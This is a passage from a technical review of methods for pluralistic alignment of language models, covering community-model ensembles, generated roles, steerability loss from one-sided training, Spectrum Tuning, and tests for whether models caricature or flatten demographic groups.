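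These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On OpinionQA, the community models raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.4%, but on the health questions, many of them from the same surveys, they lowered it from 54.5% to 48.7%. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the method is general-purpose and works poorly in a specialized field. They may be right, because the community models learned from political news and Reddit rather than from writing about illness. But the main models were about as accurate on the health questions as on the full set, so the health questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Differences in how the two teams ran the method could also explain the conflicting results, and neither set of experiments rules this out.

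The method did better on distributions. The community models reduced the chat version's distance in 15 of 16 comparisons (one on moral dilemmas and one on opinion polls for each main model). With ChatGPT, for example, the distance on polls fell from 0.374 to 0.274. In 10 of the 16, the community models also beat a prompt that simply asked for realistic proportions.

With no community models and no special prompt, the base models were closer to the target than the chat versions with six community models in 14 of 16 comparisons. When Shetty and colleagues added the community models to the base versions, the distance to the target rose in 11 cases and fell in 5. This suggests that much of the benefit of community models comes from undoing the overconfidence of chat models. The entropy of ChatGPT's answers, which rose from 0.32 to 1.06 when community models were added, is consistent with that.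 Anyone who has access to the base model might do better to use it directly.

### Generated roles instead of trained communities

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, dropped the community training. Their method, EthosAgents, generates six roles for each question. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, writes a short description of each role that gives its name, core value, ethical framework, right or duty, emotion and position in the situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and feels a duty to reduce harm to the population.

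Another model, by default Qwen2.5-7B, then writes a comment of about 180 words from each role's perspective. Qwen2.5-7B is about the same size as the community models. As in Modular Pluralism, the main model picks one comment, averages over all of them or summarizes them.

Zhong and colleagues tested EthosAgents on VITAL with seven of the eight main models and report that it generally did best in all three modes. Their more detailed results are less favorable. On the opinion questions, EthosAgents with comments from Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Modular Pluralism for six of the seven main models, but it was less accurate than the main model alone for six of the seven.

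When DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the comments, ChatGPT's accuracy on the opinion questions rose from 49.9% to 74.0%, compared with 54.5% for ChatGPT alone. EthosAgents now beat the main model alone in four of seven cases. DeepSeek-V3 may simply be better at predicting what Americans think, and its comments may contain the answer. In that case, one could ask DeepSeek-V3 directly, but Zhong and colleagues don't report its accuracy by itself.

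On moral dilemmas, the trained communities came closer to the target distributions than EthosAgents with Qwen comments for every main model. Their distances ranged from 0.208 to 0.254, compared with 0.234 to 0.281 for EthosAgents. Any overall advantage for the generated roles in that setup must therefore come from the poll questions.

Zhong and colleagues also ran both methods on general questions from the original tests, with Llama-2-13B as the main model. EthosAgents had a distance of 0.38, while Modular Pluralism had 0.56. But *Modular Pluralism* reports a distance of 0.286 for its method on GlobalOpinionQA with the same main model, and 0.322 for the main model alone. The new test used only the first 1,000 cases, which may have been unusual, but a score about twice as bad as the original suggests that something else differed too. Until someone reproduces the original scores, the comparison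 is weak evidence about which method is better.

### What does the community training contribute?

Measuring the effect of community training would require replacing the six fine-tuned models with six copies of the original Mistral model, prompting each copy with the perspective it should take, and changing nothing else. Several of these experiments come close to this comparison, but none matches it exactly.

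The original baselines show that adding text to the prompt is not enough. ChatGPT's accuracy on OpinionQA fell by 7 points when it was given a comment from one community model, chosen by the model's description, but rose by 3 points when it could choose among six finished comments. For Llama's chat version, using one comment increased the distance on GlobalOpinionQA, while averaging over six reduced it. So choosing among comments and averaging over them both matter, but they might work just as well with comments from models that had no community training.

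Shetty and colleagues tried something close to this in the Overton mode. They gave an untuned Mistral model health-related roles, such as patient or community health worker, and had GPT-4o pick the six most relevant of 60 roles for each situation. The model's six comments together covered 44.2% of the values that people might raise, compared with 47.8% for the trained community models. With ten roles, coverage rose to 49.4%. The community training therefore contributed at most a few points, although the comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o helped choose the roles. The test measured only which values the comments mentioned, not whether the views matched those of any real community.

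The training may have been too light to change the models much. *Modular Pluralism* reports a single pass through the text at a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suh and colleagues, who also used LoRA to fine-tune models of the same size, used a rate of 0.0002, which is 200 times as high. This difference is only a reason for suspicion, because the effect also depends on the number of training steps.

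The published examples add to that suspicion. On whether to put an injured animal out of its misery, all six community models wrote comments that accept euthanasia in some circumstances, and several recommend compassion and advice from a vet. The summary also mentions people who believe humans have no right to end an animal's life, but the main model added that view itself. Two examples are too few to be conclusive, and the comments may differ more on other topics.

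The strongest evidence for community training is the test with the Asian and African models, where adding each model improved results for the relevant countries without changing results for the others. Still, prompting an untuned model to describe African or Asian norms might have had the same effect.

### What the weights mean

*Modular Pluralism* describes the weights as population shares and suggests using the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents for the United States. In the experiments, however, all communities had equal weight, so left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text each counted for a third of the result, and news counted for as much as Reddit.

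Those proportions have no obvious connection to a population, since the text comes from journalists and people who like to post on Reddit. Even for the United States, the share of registered Republicans isn't the share of people whose opinions resemble right-leaning news. For Japan, it is hard to say what the right weight for American conservative news would mean. The researchers named the country in the prompt, so any knowledge of Japanese opinion had to come mostly from the models' earlier training.

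The choice of weights can change the result even when the comments and the main model stay the same. In the three-community example, 68% of the answers were "very likely" or "somewhat likely". With weights of 0.15 for the left-leaning comment, 0.25 for the centrist one and 0.60 for the right-leaning one, that share would fall to 52%.

Equal weights also give influence to whoever draws the boundaries between communities. If a developer splits the left-leaning community, one of three, into two and keeps all the weights equal, the left's share rises from a third to a half even though nobody's views have changed. Population weights avoid this problem only if everyone belongs to exactly one community. In a pool with models for both conservatives and Africans, a conservative Nigerian belongs to two.

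One alternative is to fit the weights to survey results, much as Wang and colleagues did with their simulated respondents. This would probably be more accurate, but the weights would be correction factors rather than population shares, and fitting them would require the survey data that the method was meant to do without.

Someone also has to decide which communities to include. *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that hateful fringe groups might seek representation and that a badly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes. Giving such a group a small weight would limit its influence on the average, but would not help in the steering mode, where the main model can pick any comment in the pool.

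### What the ensemble costs

*Modular Pluralism* estimates that six community models add about 10% to the computation of a system like GPT-4. Because GPT-4's size is not public, the estimate compares the six models' combined 42 billion parameters with the 405 billion of the largest Llama 3 model. For steering, the estimate is only 1.7%, assuming that just one community model has to run. But the main model chooses among comments from all six, so all six have to run first.

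These estimates also leave out the main model's extra processing, which can be much larger. Suppose a multiple-choice question is 100 tokens long and each comment is 200. In the distributional mode, the main model processes the question separately with each of the six comments, which takes 1,800 tokens, or 18 times the 100 needed without comments. In the steering mode, it processes the question once with all six comments and again with the chosen one, which takes 1,600 tokens. The relative increase is smaller for long responses. For a 500-token essay written from a 100-token prompt, steering would raise the main model's total from 600 tokens to 2,100, or 3.5 times as many.

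LoRA keeps storage cheap, and the community models can write their comments at the same time, which shortens the wait.

Replacing the trained community models with generated roles avoids the training but saves little time when the system runs. Zhong and colleagues report that writing six comments took 6.01 seconds on average with EthosAgents and 6.11 seconds with the trained models. The EthosAgents figure excludes the time DeepSeek-R1 took to generate the roles, although a developer could prepare and reuse them. Using fewer comments would save more time. In the Overton mode, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, three roles covered 43.7% of the relevant values, compared with 44.3% for six.

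## Preserving steerability and variety during general post-training

Community models can offset a main model's overconfidence, but they don't remove it. The alternative is to change the post-training that causes it. Post-training can narrow a model by giving it a default view, which it states whenever a prompt doesn't name one, and by making it worse at adopting a different view when asked.

A narrow default reduces distributional pluralism, but it may be acceptable if users can override it. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat as long as it stops when a user says they are vegan. If the model also loses the ability to switch, it can only serve people whose preferences already match the default.

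### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues ran controlled experiments to test whether training a default into a model also makes it harder to steer. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them, so the answers don't represent any real population.

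For each dimension, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each side, which made twelve copies per model. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the others, for testing. They then measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no view.
- **Steerability:** how often it gives the right answer to a question under both of two instructions, one to follow the trained side and one to follow the opposite side.
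- **Recognition:** how often it correctly matches both answers to a question with the principles they express. The prompt makes clear that it isn't asking for the model's own choice.

A model that always picks the trained side would score zero on both steerability and recognition. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, including those for a repair described below.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After repair |
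|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The starting default is 50% by construction, because for every copy trained towards one side there is another trained towards the opposite side.)

The damage extended well beyond the training topics. On questions about work and family, the default was 99% and steerability was about 1%. The models had therefore learned to favor a value, not just a set of answers.

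A model can learn a strong default and remain steerable. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization, it adopted the trained default almost completely at every setting they tried. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty for moving away from the original model (β = 0.5), but both fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 20).

Disagreement in the training data gave limited protection. The researchers trained reward models for Llama after reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the default reached 93%, compared with 92% with no reversals. With 45% reversed, it reached 70%. The reward models trained on the 75–25 mix favored the majority answer on nearly every question, so almost none of the disagreement reached the language model. These figures are less reliable than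 those for fine-tuning, because most of the reward-trained models put less than 40% of their probability on the two answer letters.

The experiments show what one-sided training can do, but not what happens in a typical chatbot, because real post-training combines many goals. They also used only one training run per setting.

### Has the model forgotten the other view?

Steering could fail because the model can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but doesn't comply. On CDEval, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the failures.

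The model may still understand the other view. The recognition test offers the same pairs of answers as the steering test, so a model that has learned to pick the individualist option whenever it sees such a pair would fail both, even if it still understood collectivism.

The free-text results support this explanation. The researchers removed the answer options, asked Llama to respond in its own words and had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rate each response from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the view in question. When prompted for the side that training opposed, Llama averaged 6.28 before training and 5.12 after it. The trained model could still argue for a view it almost never selected in the multiple-choice test.

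The trained default carried over more strongly. When the prompt contained no view, the average score moved from 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained side, even though the model had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

A stronger penalty didn't preserve steering in free text, at least when Llama was trained on a learned reward. Models with a fairly strong penalty (β = 10) ended with an average steering score of 4.3, compared with 5.4 for those with the weakest (β = 1,000). The decline in steering depended more on how long training lasted than on the strength of the penalty.

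A second experiment also casts doubt on the link between recognition and steering. It used political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposing majorities. Before training, Llama could be steered on 46% of the test questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so it must have followed both instructions on many questions where it failed the recognition test. One-sided training then lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so lost recognition can't explain the drop in steerability.

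### Repairing steerability with recognition questions

The repair is simple, whatever the exact cause. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models on recognition questions. In each one, the model read a principle and chose which of two answers fit it better. The questions covered both sides of each dimension, and none instructed the model to adopt a view.

After a few updates, steerability on the test questions rose from nearly zero to over 90%, and the final models kept a 90% default. This quick recovery suggests that training had not erased the models' knowledge of the other view. In free text, the steering score rose to 6.63 for both sides, higher than before any training. On the Pew political questions, steerability reached 66%, compared with 46% originally, and the default stayed at 90%.

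The repair varied more across models than these averages suggest. In ten of the twelve CDEval models, the default stayed at 92% or higher, but in one it fell to 35%. Some models also wrote more malformed text, and in the worst case only 21% of the free-text answers were usable.

The researchers acknowledge that recognition and steering prompts have very similar wording. The models may just have relearned to pay attention to a stated principle, which would still be useful. But each repair used questions about the dimension that had collapsed. If a repair doesn't generalize to other values, a developer would need labeled pairs of answers for every disagreement that matters.

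### What instruction tuning changes in released models

Sorensen and colleagues looked for the same problem in models that people use, comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In a typical task, the model sees one person's answers to several questions and must predict their next one.

Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models for. On eight tests of general ability, where each question has a correct answer, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples in a prompt, but they did worse when the examples had to override their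 default predictions.

The next table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, averaged over prompts containing 1 to 21 of the person's earlier answers. It includes Spectrum Tuning, the method Sorensen and colleagues propose. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
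|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| | Accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | Loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| | Accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama | Loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| | Accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Instruction tuning barely changed Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy, but it more than doubled their loss. A loss of 4.10 after tuning corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the real answer, compared with 22% for the base model. The main problem was therefore overconfidence. On average, instruction-tuned Gemma's confidence differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the base model.

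Temperature scaling, which halved GPT-4's error in the earlier comparison of measures, might fix part of this without any training.

One could also use the base model. Sorensen (2025) explains in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that base models are easier to steer and better at matching distributions, but harder to use because they follow instructions poorly. Spectrum Tuning is an attempt to improve both.

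### How Spectrum Tuning works

The training data come from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks drawn from over 40 sources. The largest part consists of judgments by individual people, such as survey answers or ratings of chatbot replies. Other tasks contain interchangeable items, such as baby names or poems of a certain type, or random draws from a known process, such as flips of a biased coin. Spectrum Tuning uses about 38,800 training sequences and works as follows:

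1. Start from a base model.
2. Pick a task and write a short description of it, for example that the answers all come from one survey respondent.
3. Put several examples from the task in random order. Each has an output, such as an answer, and may have an input, such as a question.
4. Join the description and examples into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each part starts and each output ends.
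5. Train the model to predict the next token, but calculate the loss only on the outputs and their end markers.
6. Go through the data once.

One in five sequences has no description, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. The first output in these sequences doesn't count towards the loss, because the model has no earlier examples to base a prediction on.

Restricting the loss to the outputs trains the model to predict a person's answers, not the survey's questions. Going through the data only once makes it harder for the model to memorize particular answers.

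Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, as described at the start of this report. The method relies on this property and never shows the model a distribution directly. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability over every answer that fits, in realistic proportions. For each later output, it can use the earlier ones to narrow its prediction.

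In the coin task, suppose the coins in the training data have every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, equally often. Before any flips, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is a 50% chance of heads. After nine heads in ten flips, it is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%. A model that still predicted 50% would be ignoring the evidence, while one that predicted 99% would be too confident and would have a high loss whenever the coin landed tails. Learning about a person from their answers works in much the same way. The first prediction should reflect how people in general answer, and later ones should move towards how that individual answers.

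This resembles the fine-tuning on individual survey answers that Skobelev and colleagues tested, but it uses a much wider range of tasks. The hope is that the model learns to match described sources in general, including ones that weren't in the training data.

### How much does it improve on the base model?

Sorensen and colleagues tested steering on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Its accuracy was better in 3, worse in 2 and about the same in 10. On free-text tasks, it matched the base model in 28 comparisons, beat it in 4 and did worse in 1. The gain over instruction-tuned models is large, but the gain over base models is mostly better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

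The tests of distributional pluralism gave similar results. Each prompt contained a description of the setting and a question, but no example answers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, where lower is better.

| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
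| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Average of seven datasets and three models | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

On average, Spectrum Tuning's divergence is 0.159 lower than that of the instruction-tuned models, but using the base models would give 91% of that improvement. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1.

About half of its average advantage over the base models comes from one synthetic task about random draws. Without that task, the average divergence falls only from 0.082 to 0.075.

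Suh and colleagues trained on Pew polls and improved on base models' distributional alignment on an unseen dataset, the General Social Survey, although Sorensen and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier method that had done this on unseen datasets. Suh and colleagues' gains were also larger. They reduced Wasserstein distance by 34% to 42%, whereas Spectrum Tuning reduced Jensen–Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA by 8% to 10% for Gemma and Llama, and not at all for Qwen. The tests are too different for a precise comparison, but a developer who only cares about opinion surveys should probably train on opinion surveys. The case for Spectrum Tuning is that the same model can also handle other kinds of variation.

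Spectrum Tuning also makes base models more likely to give a valid answer. The divergences don't measure this because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to cover only the valid answers before comparing them with people's. The base models had put only about half of their probability on valid answers. After Spectrum Tuning, the share was over 90%, nearly as high as for the instruction-tuned models.

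### Variety and following instructions

The same advantage appears when a model has to produce many different answers. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks, each with many correct answers that a program could check, and generated 100 responses per task. The table shows the average number of distinct, valid responses.

| What the prompt contains | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
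| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

With only a description, the base models rarely gave valid responses, and the instruction-tuned models gave valid but repetitive ones. Spectrum Tuning avoided both problems. But adding three examples removed most of its advantage over the base models, so the method is most useful when a user has a description and no examples.

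Spectrum-tuned models follow simple task descriptions well but are worse at precise instructions. Human raters judged the Gemma versions' responses to two sets of 100 chat prompts. On the more open-ended set, the Spectrum-tuned model produced significantly more distinct, valid responses than either the base or the instruction-tuned version. On the other set, it did no better than the base version. Many of those prompts had specific requirements, such as answering in five words, and the model often ignored them.

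On general ability tests, Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. The method doesn't teach them to refuse, so they also try to match any description they are given, including harmful ones. Sorensen and colleagues present them as an alternative to chat models for certain tasks, and suggest that giving the best single chat reply may conflict with representing a distribution faithfully.

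In an additional experiment, applying Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models gave the same average divergence, 0.069. Steering was slightly worse, with a loss 5% to 8% higher. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't permanently prevent a model from matching distributions. The comparison doesn't measure whether the model would still be a good assistant afterwards, which is the important question for a chatbot.

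Both the data and the format mattered. Training on a tenth of the data gave an average divergence of 0.086, no better than that of the base models. Training on the same number of sequences from tasks with a single correct answer gave 0.111. All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much Spectrum Tuning would help much larger ones.

### Setting the mix of views during reward training

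Spectrum Tuning doesn't use a reward, so it can't teach a model which responses people find helpful. Stance-distribution matching, the method from Dierking and colleagues mentioned earlier, adds a third term to the usual reward objective:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) · KL(p_π ‖ q)

In this new penalty, p_π is the share of the model's responses that express each view, q is the developer's target mix, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger.

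In the earlier two-group example with β = 10, setting a target of 58% and η = 1 would lower the ideal share of view A from 96% to 64%. Even with unlimited reward pressure, that share would rise only to 66%, whereas under ordinary training it would approach 100%.

The new penalty depends only on the total share of each view. Suppose A's 96% consists of a clear statement at 72% and a clumsy one at 24%. Moving probability from the clumsy statement to the clear one doesn't change A's total, so it doesn't affect the new penalty. The reward and the original penalty alone determine the ratio between the two statements. When A's total falls to 64%, the shares become 48% and 16%, so the clear statement is still three times as common.

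To identify the view in each response, Dierking and colleagues use GPT-5.6-Luna to decide which prompts are relevant to a value and to rate the responses to those prompts from 1 to 7. They estimate the current mix of views from a running tally of about 256 recent ratings. They then add reward to responses whose view is too rare relative to the target and subtract it from those whose view is too common.

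The tally pools all the relevant prompts because estimating a separate mix for each would take many more samples. Pooling makes the target much weaker, because a model could always recommend deferring to authority in questions about school and always recommend challenging it in questions about sport, and still have a 50–50 mix overall. Distributional pluralism, as defined at the start of this report, applies to each question, so the pooled method doesn't ensure it, though the researchers argue that the overall mix is what matters in use. Their proof about the ideal result covers only the version that treats each prompt separately.

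The test so far consists of two training runs with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In each run, the reward favored one side of one cultural dimension, while the new penalty applied to another dimension. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The rewarded side still dominated its own dimension, rising from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second.

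The method can therefore move a mix of views towards a target during reward training, but both runs ended well short of it. In the second run, most of the improvement came from the model giving fewer neutral answers. The researchers chose the targets themselves rather than drawing them from a human population, and used the same model as judge in training and testing. They did not test whether the resulting models remain steerable, leaving that to future work, and they suggest combining the method with recognition tuning.

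## Checking that the model represents a group and does not caricature it

A model whose answers change when a prompt names a group can still be wrong about the group. It may exaggerate how much the group differs from other people, or give nearly everyone in the group the same opinion. Average distances can hide both faults, so a developer needs further checks after training. Wu and Bodhwani recommend several, but illustrate them with hypothetical numbers and don't run them on trained models.

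### Moving past the target

The basic check uses Δ, Wu and Bodhwani's steering measure described earlier. Δ measures how much closer the model's answers get to a group's real answers when the prompt names the group.

Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, and 40% of the model's answers support it when the prompt names no group. The table shows several possible results of steering. It uses total variation, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap between the two percentages.

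| Support when steered | Distance from the group | Δ | Share of the needed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.05 | +0.15 | 75% |
| 65% | 0.05 | +0.15 | 125% |
| 75% | 0.15 | +0.05 | 175% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 200% |
| 95% | 0.35 | −0.15 | 275% |

The model in the last row moves the most, by 55 percentage points, and ends up further from the group than it started. Δ reveals this error but not milder ones. A model that stops at 55% gets the same Δ as one that overshoots to 65%, and a model that moves twice as far as it should gets the same Δ as one whose answers don't change when the group is named.

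The last column separates these cases. It shows the model's movement as a percentage of the movement needed, so anything above 100% is an overshoot. The ratio is unstable when the unsteered model is already close to the group. For questions with several answers, a developer has to calculate it for each answer or for the average position on the scale.

Δ can also fall when training succeeds. Suppose an untrained model's distance from the group is 0.30 without steering and 0.20 with it, and training reduces these distances to 0.12 and 0.08. Δ drops from 0.10 to 0.04, although the model is now much closer to the group both with and without steering. Reporting all four distances makes this improvement visible. Naming the wrong group, as Suh and colleagues did with SubPOP, then tests whether the improvement depends on naming the right one.

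### Questions on which groups agree

Some of the most informative test questions are those that the groups answer in nearly the same way. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a model amplifies stereotypes if it produces false differences between groups on such questions.

Suppose 71% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans say they trust their doctor (these figures are also invented). An unsteered model gives that answer 50% of the time. When steered, it gives that answer 80% of the time as a Democrat and 60% as a Republican. Δ is positive for both parties, at 0.12 and 0.10, so the model passes the basic check, but it exaggerates the gap between the parties from 2 points to 20.

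Much of the existing testing is unlikely to reveal whether a model exaggerates differences between groups, because it uses only OpinionQA's contentious questions. Exaggeration lowers a model's score less on those questions than on ones where people mostly agree.

Finding suitable questions takes large samples. With 100 respondents in each party, chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 6 points, so a survey could show agreement where there is none. With 1,000 in each, the typical shift would be about 2 points.

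### Rewording the label

Steering should also work when the prompt describes the same group in different words. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a single word in the prompt can dominate the condition the developer intended. For example, a model might respond to "evangelical" with political associations that it doesn't produce for "born-again Protestant".

The new wording has to refer to the same people. Replacing "Republican" with "conservative" changes the group, because surveys record party and ideology separately and the two groups answer differently. It is safer to change only the format, for example by giving the party as a survey answer, in a first-person sentence or in an instruction to answer as a Republican.

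The effect of rewording a group's description should be compared with the real difference between groups. If two wordings for Republicans produce distributions 0.10 apart, and Republicans and Democrats are only 0.08 apart in the survey, the wording changes the model's answers by more than the two parties actually differ. Survey-trained models could plausibly have this problem, since SubPOP's training examples present every group in the same question-and-answer format. Wu and Bodhwani add that naming a group should not change the model's unrelated abilities.

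### Keeping rare answers

Total variation can miss the loss of a minority view. The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Suh and colleagues used as their training loss, is more sensitive to it. Suppose 10% of a group choose an answer and the model's probability for it falls from 1% to 0.1%. Total variation rises by at most 0.009, but the divergence rises by about 0.23. Training on this divergence therefore gives rare answers some protection, unlike training only on the most common answer.

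One simple check is to list every answer that at least 5% of a group chose and count how many of them the model gives a probability below 1%. This works best when the developer can see the model's probability for each option. If the developer can only sample answers, an answer with a true probability of 5% will be missing from a set of 30 samples about a fifth of the time, but will almost always appear in a set of 100.

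The survey has the same limitation, because an opinion held by 2% of a group will be missing from a random sample of 100 members about 13% of the time. If no respondent from a small group gave a particular answer, that is therefore weak evidence that the model should give it zero probability.

### How much information a group label contains

These checks assume that a group's name helps predict its members' answers. If it helps little, a faithful model's answers should barely change when the group is named. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much a model can learn from such labels. They combined five datasets in which Americans rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in total. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings.

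Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds, then tested it on new texts rated by people from the training data and on ratings by people who were not in that data. The table compares the results with those of the text-only model.

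| Added to the text | New texts, familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | Small, consistent gain | Almost no gain |
| ID number | Much larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Both | About the same as the ID number alone | Almost no gain |

The demographic attributes had helped with familiar people, so their failure is more surprising than that of an unfamiliar ID number, which nobody would expect to help.

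The explanation seems to be that a combination of four attributes often identifies one person. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree. Orlikowski and colleagues found that attributes helped most for raters with a unique combination and gave no consistent gain for those with a common one. The model had mostly learned how individuals rate texts, using their attributes to identify them.

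When a method trains on detailed profiles of individual respondents, a test on the same people's answers to new questions could show a large gain that has nothing to do with their groups. This is less of a problem for SubPOP because each training example gives the answers of a whole group.

The experiment is weaker evidence about distributions. The training data for the new-people test came from 86 to 1,036 people per task, which is few for learning how four attributes combine. The accuracy score also counts only the model's single predicted rating. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment offensive. Predicting "offensive" for everyone is right 55% of the time in an evenly mixed sample, and using each person's gender can't improve on that. Yet a model must reproduce the 10-point difference to match both groups' distributions.

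### Demographics compared with written values

A measure based on the model's probabilities can detect such differences. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, define the usable information in a description of a person as the amount by which it lowers a trained model's average loss:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

In the offensive-comment example, knowing a person's gender would lower the loss from 0.688 to 0.683. So a label can barely help predict what one person thinks and still correspond to a real difference between groups.

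A value profile is a short text about a person's values, such as a high tolerance for offensive language or a strong belief in individual liberty. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads some of a person's ratings or survey answers and writes a profile that would explain them.
2. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, trains to predict people's other answers from their profiles.
3. The researchers test the second model on people who were not in its training data.

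One study compared profiles with demographics and with the original example answers on six datasets, focusing on the four large ones, which cover US opinion, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. The example answers contained the most information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of it. Demographics generally added little, and the gain was not statistically significant, even though some datasets recorded as many as 20 attributes.

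OpinionQA was the only one of the five datasets with demographics where value profiles did not contain more information than demographics, and political affiliation was highly predictive. This fits with *Beyond Demographics*, whose tasks all concerned how people perceive a text. A party label should have a large effect on answers about gun laws and perhaps almost none on whether an email sounds polite. A model that reacts equally strongly in both cases is probably relying on a stereotype. But everyone in the OpinionQA data answered the same questions, so the result shows that party predicts new people's answers to familiar questions. It does not test whether party predicts answers to new questions.

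Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups by finding a few profiles that best predicted everyone's answers. Two groups retained 51% of the usable information on OpinionQA and 60% on DICES, a dataset about toxic chatbot replies. When OpinionQA respondents were sorted into four groups, one consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method had no access to their politics. On DICES, the groups cut across every demographic category and differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxicity, so a developer who steers by nationality or age on such questions is using the wrong attribute.

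Value profiles also need checking, because several different values could explain the same answers and the model that writes the profile may pick the wrong one. In one test, Gemini correctly matched two profiles to two answer distributions 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the trained model responds to profiles in an understandable way. It doesn't show whether the model overshoots, particularly because the researchers picked the pairs of profiles that produced the most different answers.

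Models also represent online communities better when given evidence of what members think. In tests on CommunityBench, Lin and Wei found that models predicted a Reddit community's preferences better from a summary of its posts than from basic information such as its name, and better still from the original conversations. Models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers, about which they probably had less information to begin with.

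### Flattening and exaggeration

Researchers use "flattening" to mean either that a model understates disagreement within a group or that it understates differences between groups.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the way developers train language models makes them likely to misrepresent demographic groups and erase their internal variety. They support this with tests of four models and studies of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can essentialize it, or treat a characteristic such as race or gender as if it determined what a person thinks. Matching the percentages of a group's answers more accurately would not fully answer that objection, because prompting this way would still treat the label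 as the reason for the answer.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure the second fault. For each survey question, they average the countries' answer distributions and calculate how far each country is from that average. They take the mean over all countries and questions, for the model and for real people:

CD = average over questions and countries of JS(country's answers, average of all countries)

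CDP = CD for the model / CD for people

A score of 100% means that the model's countries differ from each other as much as real ones do. A lower score means that the model flattens these differences, and a higher one means that it exaggerates them, which Chae and colleagues call caricature. Developers could apply the same calculation to political parties or age groups.

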